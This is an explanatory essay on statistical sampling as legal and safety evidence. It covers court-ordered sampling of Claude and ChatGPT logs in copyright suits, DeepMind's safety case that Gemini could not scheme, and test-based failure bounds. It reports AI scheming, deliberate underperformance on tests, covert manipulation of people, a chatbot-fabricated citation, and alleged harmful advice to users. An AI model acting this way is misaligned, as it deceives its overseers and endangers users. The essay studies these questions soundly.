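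Federal district courts have disagreed about whether the government can use a sample to prove liability in these suits. Kennedy's complaint in *Lies and Statistics* (2019) that courts had so far rejected statistical methods that would make the suits much cheaper was therefore slightly too sweeping. Healthcare Law Insights describes a decision from the Eastern District of Tennessee that let the government extrapolate from a sample of patient records to prove liability. The court acknowledged that the question was novel, stressed that the defendant could attack the method, and pointed out that the government was not relying on the sample for every element of its case. In 2015, a federal judge in South Carolina did not allow this in a case against the nursing home operator Agape, because each claim depended on a particular patient's medical condition. The Fourth Circuit later declined to settle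 the question.

Law360's *Tyson Provides Road Map For Use Of Sampling In FCA Cases* (2016) sets out the arguments for and against using sampling to prove liability under the False Claims Act. Defendants call it another "trial by formula" that could ruin a company based on a few claims. The Justice Department replies that without sampling, the largest frauds would escape full liability. These cases are closer to the dispute over Nixon's papers than to *Wal-Mart*, because a single plaintiff receives the money and it matters less which particular claims were false.

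Sampling does not help prove that the defendant acted knowingly. If records show that 30% of patients received unnecessary therapy, the cause could be careless doctors or a misunderstood rule. The government needs other evidence of knowledge, such as an executive's instruction to bill every patient for the maximum number of hours. That instruction would also make the sample more convincing, because it would give a jury reason to think that the unreviewed claims were false too.

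## How have courts sampled the outputs of AI models?

In two copyright disputes, US judges have had to decide which of a chatbot's conversations could represent the rest. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic, which develops Claude, in California over its use of their song lyrics. In New York, news organizations and authors are suing OpenAI over the articles and books it used to build ChatGPT. The two companies had stored too many conversations for anyone to read them all, so the parties argued about samples.

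These were arguments about discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. To decide what a company must hand over, a judge weighs how useful the material is against the burden of producing it. The ruling does not decide what the material proves, and an expert who later relies on the sample in court still has to satisfy Rule 702.

### A sample that Anthropic may not disown

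The publishers wanted evidence of how often people used Claude to get lyrics. That evidence was in six months of prompts and outputs, from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024. In *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025), Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, put the dataset at hundreds of millions of records.

In the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen recognized that searching all the prompt and output records raised problems of feasibility and burden, so she ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample." The sample had to keep each prompt with its output and include records from before and after October 18, 2023, when the publishers sued.

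Statisticians would not normally call a sample statistically significant. They use the term for a result that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Chen took the judge to mean a representative sample, large enough to estimate accurately how often users asked for lyrics.

The order also barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample did not represent the six-month dataset. Anthropic lost this argument before anyone had drawn the sample, unlike Tyson, which had weakened its own position by never asking for a hearing on the workers' study. The bar seems fair because Anthropic held the data and van Keulen had largely adopted Anthropic's approach. Without it, Anthropic could have produced the sample and then attacked it if the results were unfavorable. But the bar covers only those six months, so Anthropic can still argue that later versions of Claude behave differently.

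### How a rare event leads to 5 million records

The parties could not agree on a sample size, so van Keulen set one in May 2025, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*. She used the experts' formula:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (p × E²)

Here n is the number of records to draw, and Z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. p is the expected share of records in which someone asks for lyrics, which the parties put at 0.006%, or 0.00006. E is the relative margin of error, so if E is 25%, the margin is a quarter of 0.006%, or 0.0015 percentage points either way.

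With E at 25%, the top of the fraction is 1.96² × 0.99994, or about 3.84. The bottom is 0.00006 × 0.25², or 0.00000375. The answer is 1,024,365 records, as Chen calculated. A smaller margin requires many more:

| Relative margin of error | Records needed | Lyrics requests expected | Range around 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 million | 61 | 0.0045% to 0.0075% |
| 11.3% | 5.0 million | 301 | 0.0053% to 0.0067% |
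| 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 | 0.0057% to 0.0063% |

For events as rare as these lyrics requests, the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events in the sample. The precision of a 5-million-record sample therefore depends on the roughly 300 lyrics requests in it. Anthropic has to produce all 5 million records because a random sample must be about that large to include 300 requests.

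In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), Anthropic proposed a sample of 1 million records, with a 25% margin of error, and the publishers asked for 24.5 million, with a 5% margin. The publishers argued that a million records could miss rarer events that were still central to the case, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. But a random sample is a poor way to look for something one person did. If the dataset held 500 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular record.

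The 0.006% figure was a rough guess. Nobody had run a pilot study, although Chen understood that people had read some of the records by hand while the parties negotiated search terms. The publishers accepted the figure for the sake of argument. Anthropic pointed out that the publishers had also alleged that countless users asked Claude for lyrics, and that millions of records contained the word "lyric." If the true rate were 1%, the 5 million records would include about 50,000 requests and the margin of error would fall below 1%. Guessing too low therefore makes the sample larger than necessary but the estimate is still sound, while guessing too high would have made the sample too small.

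At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins of error between 5% and 25%, and Chen accepted margins between 10% and 50%. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, which she said would balance the burden against the needs of the case. Such an odd percentage suggests that she first settled on a sample of 5 million records and then calculated the margin from it. That is reasonable in discovery, but it does not establish that an 11.3% margin is precise enough to prove anything at trial.

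By then, a citation error had also weakened Chen's declaration. Its ninth paragraph defended the 25% margin and cited a real article, with a working link, but gave an invented title and the wrong authors. Anthropic's lawyer admitted that someone had used Claude to format the citation and that a manual check had missed the mistake. Van Keulen struck the paragraph and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, which she took into account in her decision.

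### Half the sample from four weeks

The publishers had wanted to draw records from a fixed set of days before and after they sued. Chen objected that those days might not be typical, because people use Claude differently on weekends, its user base was changing rapidly, and the publishers' agents might have been testing it around the time of the lawsuit. Anthropic wanted a random sample of the entire six months.

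Van Keulen required random selection but divided the period into two strata. Anthropic had to draw 2.5 million records from the 27 days up to October 18, 2023, and another 2.5 million from the next 156 days, so half the sample came from about 15% of the period.

This sample makes it easier to compare Claude before and after the lawsuit. If traffic and lyrics requests were steady, it should include about 150 lyrics requests from before the suit, while a simple random sample of 5 million records would include only about 45.

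An estimate for the whole six months, however, has to weight each stratum by its share of all records. Suppose 0.012% of records before the suit were lyrics requests, and 0.004% of those after it. The sample would contain 300 lyrics requests from the first stratum and 100 from the second. Adding them without weighting would give 400 in 5 million, or 0.008%. If the first stratum accounts for 15% of all records, the correct figure is (0.15 × 0.012%) + (0.85 × 0.004%), or 0.0052%, so the unweighted figure is too high by about half.

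The weights should reflect each stratum's share of the records, which may differ from its share of the days. Weighting also makes the estimate for the whole period less precise. If traffic and the rate of lyrics requests were steady, the margin of error would be about 14% instead of 11.3%, because the longer stratum supplied only half the sample. Anthropic could insist on this weighting without disputing that the sample represents the six months.

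### The publishers' own prompts

If the publishers' investigators were testing Claude in the four weeks before the lawsuit, their prompts were in the same logs as everyone else's. Suppose the logs from those weeks contained 75 million records, including 3,000 in which investigators asked for lyrics. A random sample of 2.5 million would include about 100 of the investigators' requests. If ordinary users asked for lyrics 0.006% of the time, the sample would also include about 150 of their requests, so the investigators' prompts would make lyrics requests look two-thirds more common than they were among ordinary users.

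By October 2025, the publishers planned to use the sample to argue that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics were ineffective. They also had their own tests, from which they had given Anthropic nearly 5,000 prompts and outputs that they relied on. Van Keulen had let them withhold the rest as confidential legal work, so Anthropic could not tell how many attempts had failed for each one that succeeded.

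Van Keulen then ordered a partial disclosure, which Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) describes. The publishers had to reveal how many of their prompts were in the 5-million-record sample, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. These counts would let Anthropic separate the testers from ordinary users and see how often the testers failed.

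The parties also disagreed about a set of roughly 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by searching for the songs in the lawsuit. The publishers objected that figures from this set could be misleading because it was not a random sample. They were right, since a search for song titles will make requests for lyrics look common in any set of logs. The publishers still planned to use the set to show that particular users had obtained particular lyrics, and a search is a good way to find such examples.

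In March 2026 the publishers asked the judge to decide parts of the case without a trial. Their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) has sections on lyrics in Claude's outputs and on what the publishers call Anthropic's "after-the-fact" adoption of guardrails.

### The conversations that users delete

OpenAI did not normally keep ChatGPT conversations for long if users deleted them or held them in a "Temporary Chat," so its stored logs are an incomplete sampling frame. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang suggested that someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the conversation afterwards. If many people did this, the logs would be missing conversations the newspapers were looking for.

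On May 13, 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even those that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. This was a reason to keep the data, but not evidence of how many users did so.

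OpenAI proposed a way to measure the difference in a draft order that it filed in the Southern District of New York, *Proposed Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025). The comparison had four steps:

1. OpenAI would draw 5 million records at random from all US consumer use of ChatGPT between April 14 and May 14, 2025, including deleted and temporary chats.
2. It would draw another 5 million from the same month, leaving out deleted and temporary chats.
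3. It would search the prompts in both samples for the news organizations' names and web domains, and for the word "paywall."
4. It would give the news organizations the number of matches for each term, without the conversations themselves.

OpenAI took the sample size from *Concord*. The dates were a good choice because the month ended a day after Wang's order, so publicity about it could hardly have changed what people typed. But the design would have made a difference hard to detect, because the sample with deleted chats also included ordinary stored conversations. Suppose users deleted 10% of conversations, and those were twice as likely to match a search term. If 300 records matched in the sample without deleted chats, about 330 would match in the other, and a gap of 30 could easily be chance. Comparing 5 million deleted records with 5 million stored ones would give about 600 matches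 against 300, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The two sides agreed on a plan in August 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025), Wang signed an order under which OpenAI would sample certain chats marked for deletion. If OpenAI sampled those chats separately, the comparison would have been much more sensitive than the one in the June draft.

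OpenAI carried out the sampling, but its results are not public. The court received them in September, largely redacted. *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case* (Whitford, 2025) reports that the two sides were still in dispute. A later motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) mentions the sampling again, but the lines that give its result are redacted.

In October 2025, the parties agreed that OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats had ended on September 26. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep most of what it had already set aside and let both sides seek further relief. The agreement contains no finding about deleted chats, so it is not evidence that they resembled those that were not deleted.

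### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The main sample came from the consumer logs that OpenAI had retained. The news organizations first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 through November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, out of tens of billions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considered 20 million statistically valid, while *The New York Times* wanted more, partly to show how copying had changed over time.

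Both positions are defensible. Something that happens in 0.006% of conversations would appear about 1,200 times in a sample of 20 million, which gives a relative margin of error of less than 6%. But that is only 50 times a month over 24 months, and the margin for a single month would be about 28%. The larger request is for 5 million conversations a month, the size of the entire *Concord* sample.

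The news organizations accepted a sample of 20 million conversations for the time being. But in October 2025, OpenAI offered to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The two sides also disagreed about whether *Concord* supported producing the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) replied that it had cited that case only on the question of sample size.

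Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs in November, and Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026. The judges reasoned that even conversations that did not reproduce the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Stein thought that the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that Stein accepted that Wang had not explicitly said why she rejected the search-term proposal. He thought it was enough that she had explained why the plaintiffs should get the whole sample.

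Courts also have a statistical reason to refuse a set chosen by search terms. A search for the newspaper's name would miss any conversation in which ChatGPT copied an article without naming the newspaper. If OpenAI withheld the conversations that did not match, the plaintiffs could not find out how often this happened. OpenAI could still divide the number of copied passages it had found by 20 million, but nobody else could check the count.

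In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had objected that these collections of logs were not representative.

### What OpenAI found in the sample

OpenAI now relies on the 20 million logs in its defense. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in them, a rate of 0.00012%. In the authors' case, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026), says that at most 0.00007% of logs reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books. These rates are not comparable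 with the 0.006% in *Concord*, which was a guess at how often people asked Claude for lyrics, whether or not it supplied them.

With only 24 instances, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.00008% to 0.00018%. At those rates, roughly 8,000 to 18,000 of 10 billion conversations would contain copied text. The sample therefore supports an argument that people seldom get copied articles from ChatGPT, but also shows that they sometimes do.

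Deleted conversations could matter more than sampling error. According to Belanger, the news organizations allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all conversation data in the month after the *Times* sued. If a third were missing from the entire period, and those conversations were five times as likely as the surviving ones to contain copied text, the true rate would be about 0.00028%, well above the top of the confidence interval. Copying would still be very rare. For 1% of all conversations to contain copied text, about 3% of the deleted ones would have to contain it, which is 25,000 times the rate OpenAI found in the sample.

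In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the selected logs, some because it had deleted the originals and others after a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved their articles from the internet. Random replacements would not bias the sample if the logs went missing by chance, but the reason a log is missing may be connected to what was in it, as with the claimants whom lawyers could not find in *Hilao*.

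In the motion, the plaintiffs also complain about redactions. OpenAI's first version of the sample had 19 billion of them, and Wang called it unusable. The plaintiffs say that even the later version hides some of the names and web domains they need to search for. If so, their searches could miss relevant conversations.

OpenAI rejects the accusations and says the news organizations are trying to "rewrite history," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The news organizations themselves want to keep using the 20 million logs, but only as examples of how ChatGPT uses their work. The sample does not have to be representative for that purpose, since a log in which ChatGPT copied an article shows that it did so at least once.

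## What do AI safety cases claim, and who relies on them?

The ChatGPT logs record what people had already done with a model. A developer about to release a new model has no such logs to sample, so in its safety case it has to infer from evaluations how the model will behave in use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. A safety case makes a main claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into narrower ones that would together make it true, and supports them with evidence such as test results, design documents and incident records. Arguments explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of the case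 a defeater. The developer has to answer each defeater or explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

Suppose a bank claims that its chatbot will not reveal one customer's balance to another. It might split this into two claims: the chatbot can open only the logged-in customer's account, and it never repeats details from other people's conversations. The software's access rules are evidence for the first. For the second, the bank runs an evaluation of 2,000 conversations and finds no leaks. It still needs an argument that these conversations are representative of the ones customers will have. That argument would face a defeater if the testers wrote every conversation in English and a third of the bank's customers write in Spanish.

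Developers and researchers sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published outline of a safety case about cyberattacks for placing evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel attack.

The bank's first claim is about a safeguard, because the access rules would stop a leak whatever the chatbot did. A developer can also argue that a model is incapable of causing serious harm. This inability argument usually depends heavily on evaluations.

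### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that conflict with what the developers intended. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind's headline claim was that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned." DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which is harder.

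The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
2. DeepMind gave the model tasks meant to stand in for these abilities, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.
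3. The model did poorly, so it lacks at least one of the two abilities.
4. It therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally.

Since a schemer would need both abilities, DeepMind only had to show that one was missing. How well this protects against error depends on whether errors about the two abilities are related. If there were a 10% chance of being wrong about each ability, the chance of being wrong about both would be 1% if the errors were unrelated, but 10% if one error always came with the other. The same flaw could spoil both sets of tests. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have underperformed on purpose, or that better tools might bring out abilities the testers had missed.

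The first step rests on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues thought the analogy was intuitive but had little evidence behind it. They pointed to two failures that required no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, and Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying bad code.

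These examples count against the headline claim, which covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. They count less against the narrower claim about scheming, because both were accidents. Knight Capital's loss was also well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

### From sixteen tests to a deployment

The eleven awareness tests provided less evidence than eleven distinct tests would have, because in nine of them the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted them as about three distinct tests. An expert who timed eleven workers at the pork plant would have had a similar problem if nine of them did the same job.

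The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests very informative, and two others gave weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. DeepMind had also noted that its data on human performance were sparse and noisy.

Barrett and colleagues weighed the results by asking how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. A model without situational awareness would fail the awareness tests, but so might a model that had it but used tools clumsily or gave up early. Suppose the first kind of model would fail 95% of the time and the second 60%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that the model lacks awareness at about 61% after seeing it fail. The reviewers gave no such figures because they thought any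 numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

Those two ratings differ largely because DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself and in single sessions. A model that staff use every day may have tools, stored memory and documents that give it a lot of information about its surroundings.

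### What was the case for?

The reviewers also had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

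DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not say which measurable changes would invalidate it sooner. This omission matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument says the model lacks. For example, a model that understands its situation better is usually a more useful assistant.

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had been used to support the deployment decision or was a piece of research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, but a later version of DeepMind's safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

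If DeepMind's paper was research, some of Barrett and colleagues' criticism is too harsh, because they held the paper to the standard for a deployment decision and deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe. They also had little contact with DeepMind and saw only what it had published, so a hazard analysis missing from the paper may have been confidential. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the gaps were typical of the field. But nobody should treat a research paper as permission to deploy a model, and readers could not tell whether this paper was research or a case for deployment.

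The review took six people about a day a week for three months. A developer about to release a model will not wait that long, which is a good reason to give outside reviewers the material earlier.

### What safety engineers would add

DeepMind's argument was about a finished model. Feakins and colleagues think this focus is a general weakness of AI safety cases, which take their name from safety engineering but leave out much of its method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. A traditional safety case begins during the system's design and continues until the system is retired.

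Engineers also keep a hazard log, a running record of the ways a system could cause harm and what they have done about each. They remove a hazard if they can and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation generally asks for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable," which lets the owner stop when the burden of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

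Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that, according to OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But those rates come from test scenarios, so whoever accepts the risk also accepts that the scenarios are a fair guide to real use. A hazard log would at least record who made that judgment.

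Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established methods start by defining what a system is for, who will use it and how they might misuse it, but that most AI organizations do not list possible misuses systematically. Without such a list, a developer can hardly say what population its tests are supposed to represent.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate the load on a turbine blade before anyone builds it, while AI developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work on these models. Their case is stronger on matters that don't require predicting a model's abilities, such as deciding whether earlier test results still apply after a developer updates a model between major releases.

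### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, accept that regulators will probably rely on evaluations, and ask what would have to be true for the results to show that a model is safe. The authors, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
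- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

The second assumption fails if there is another way to get the same result. For example, someone who fails a swimming test can still cross a river if there is a bridge.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model, because experts can study what such people know and want. They see no clear way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own, since it might find ways to cause harm that no human evaluator has considered. Developers also use evaluations to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such predictions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer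 to stop.

They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for believing them, unless publishing them would be dangerous. Outside experts would then review the reasons. If the reasons were inadequate, development would have to halt, even if no test had found a problem. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability."

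This is a much stricter standard than the preponderance of the evidence, and it gets stricter as the list of assumptions grows. If each assumption is independent and 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 86% for three assumptions and 70% for seven. Barnett and Thiergart also say that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so applying the rule as written to high-risk models would amount to a moratorium. Some readers will think that is the right result. The duty to declare assumptions is useful even without a moratorium, because it would have forced DeepMind to explain why a model's failure on its configuration-file tasks shows a lack of situational awareness.

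### OpenAI as author and judge

For now, it is mostly the developer's own managers who act on a safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

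OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how OpenAI says it meets its legal duties. It says that the company's evaluations measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is sensible, but it means that a low score does not by itself show that the model's abilities are low. OpenAI also considers expert testing and other evidence to reach what it calls a "holistic judgment," but it names no confidence level.

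OpenAI has counted some doubt against its own models, treating them as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It offers this as an example of its caution and does not promise to do the same every time. It also documents why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that conclusion, which DeepMind's argument largely omitted.

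In November, OpenAI also began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors inside the company should have far better access than DeepMind's reviewers had, although OpenAI still decides what to do with their findings.

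### Laws that enforce a developer's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The law therefore sets no confidence level for showing that a model is safe, and no rule for making tests representative of real use. However, a developer that promised representative tests in its framework would have to run them.

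The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times. OpenAI's framework defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, the fourth danger it covers. Under the framework, the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable." According to Forlini, the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident it complied, and it did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its separate Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replies that assessments under the Preparedness Framework do not cover loss of control.

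A court could probably settle much of that dispute from OpenAI's own documents, without evaluating the quality of the tests. It would have to decide whether "where appropriate and practicable" excuses a release with no published tiers. Such laws are easiest to enforce when a developer has promised something specific, which unfortunately gives developers a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

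SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk comes closer to requiring a judgment of the evidence. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer announced that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, after testing only a version without the tools its customers use. To decide whether the statement was reasonable, a court might well have to consider how closely the tests resembled real use.

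The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by calling for evaluations with external validity, meaning that their results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It also calls for testers to set the model up as people are expected to use it. Like SB 53, it leaves developers to define the acceptable level of risk and does not specify a probability. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Under that act, the European Commission can fine a developer of such models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include giving the Commission misleading information in response to a formal request.

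New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York, like California, will mostly enforce documents that developers write themselves. Barrett and colleagues cite the act's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is a single incident that kills or severely injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

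Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits help will depend on what the auditors examine, because an auditor who only confirms that a developer ran the tests in its framework could approve a safety case with the same weaknesses as DeepMind's.

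### The states' suits over ChatGPT

State attorneys general are challenging a different kind of safety claim. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

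These suits concern what OpenAI told the public, and the harms they describe mostly happen to one person at a time. Even a sound safety case about catastrophic risk could fail as a defense, because it would not cover a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice.

The evidence the states need will depend on what OpenAI said. If it said that ChatGPT never does something, one authentic conversation could prove it wrong. If it said that harmful answers are rare, the states would need a sample of ordinary use, and might argue over ChatGPT logs as the newspapers did.

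## How much does a run of clean tests show?

The bank in the previous section ran 2,000 test conversations with its chatbot and found no leaks. Suppose those conversations were independent random draws from the ones its customers will have. This assumption favors the bank, since tests may not resemble real use that closely. A chatbot that leaks in one of every 2,000 conversations on average would still produce no leaks in the test about 37% of the time. The clean result puts an upper limit on the leak rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

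### Three divided by the number of tests

If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. The ceiling is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. For the bank's 2,000 tests, the ceiling is about 0.15%. Drogin's testimony in *Duran* that 21 witnesses supported only an 87% finding fits the same calculation.

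Each tenfold reduction in the ceiling takes ten times as many clean tests:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,000 |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. A developer could run three million tests without a failure and still have a thousand failures a day, or none, on a service with a billion daily uses. The sample-size formula from *Concord v. Anthropic* cannot narrow this range, because it measures error relative to a rate, and a clean run contains no failures from which to estimate one.

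The ceiling also depends on somebody noticing the failures. If the bank's grader catches only half of all leaks, the ceiling doubles to 0.3%.

The developer also has to set the number of tests in advance. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, so a developer who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a clean run. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

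Published failure rates of 0% often lack the details needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer gives the number of tests and the rounding rule. For example, four failures in 1,000 tests round to 0% at the nearest whole percent, but the ceiling on the failure rate is then about 0.9%, compared with about 0.3% for no failures.

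### How far should a clean run change anyone's mind?

AdvBench, a widely cited safety benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. If a model passes them all, the ceiling on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much such a result should shift belief between the hypothesis that the model fails at some worrying rate p and the hypothesis that it fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, which for n clean tests is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

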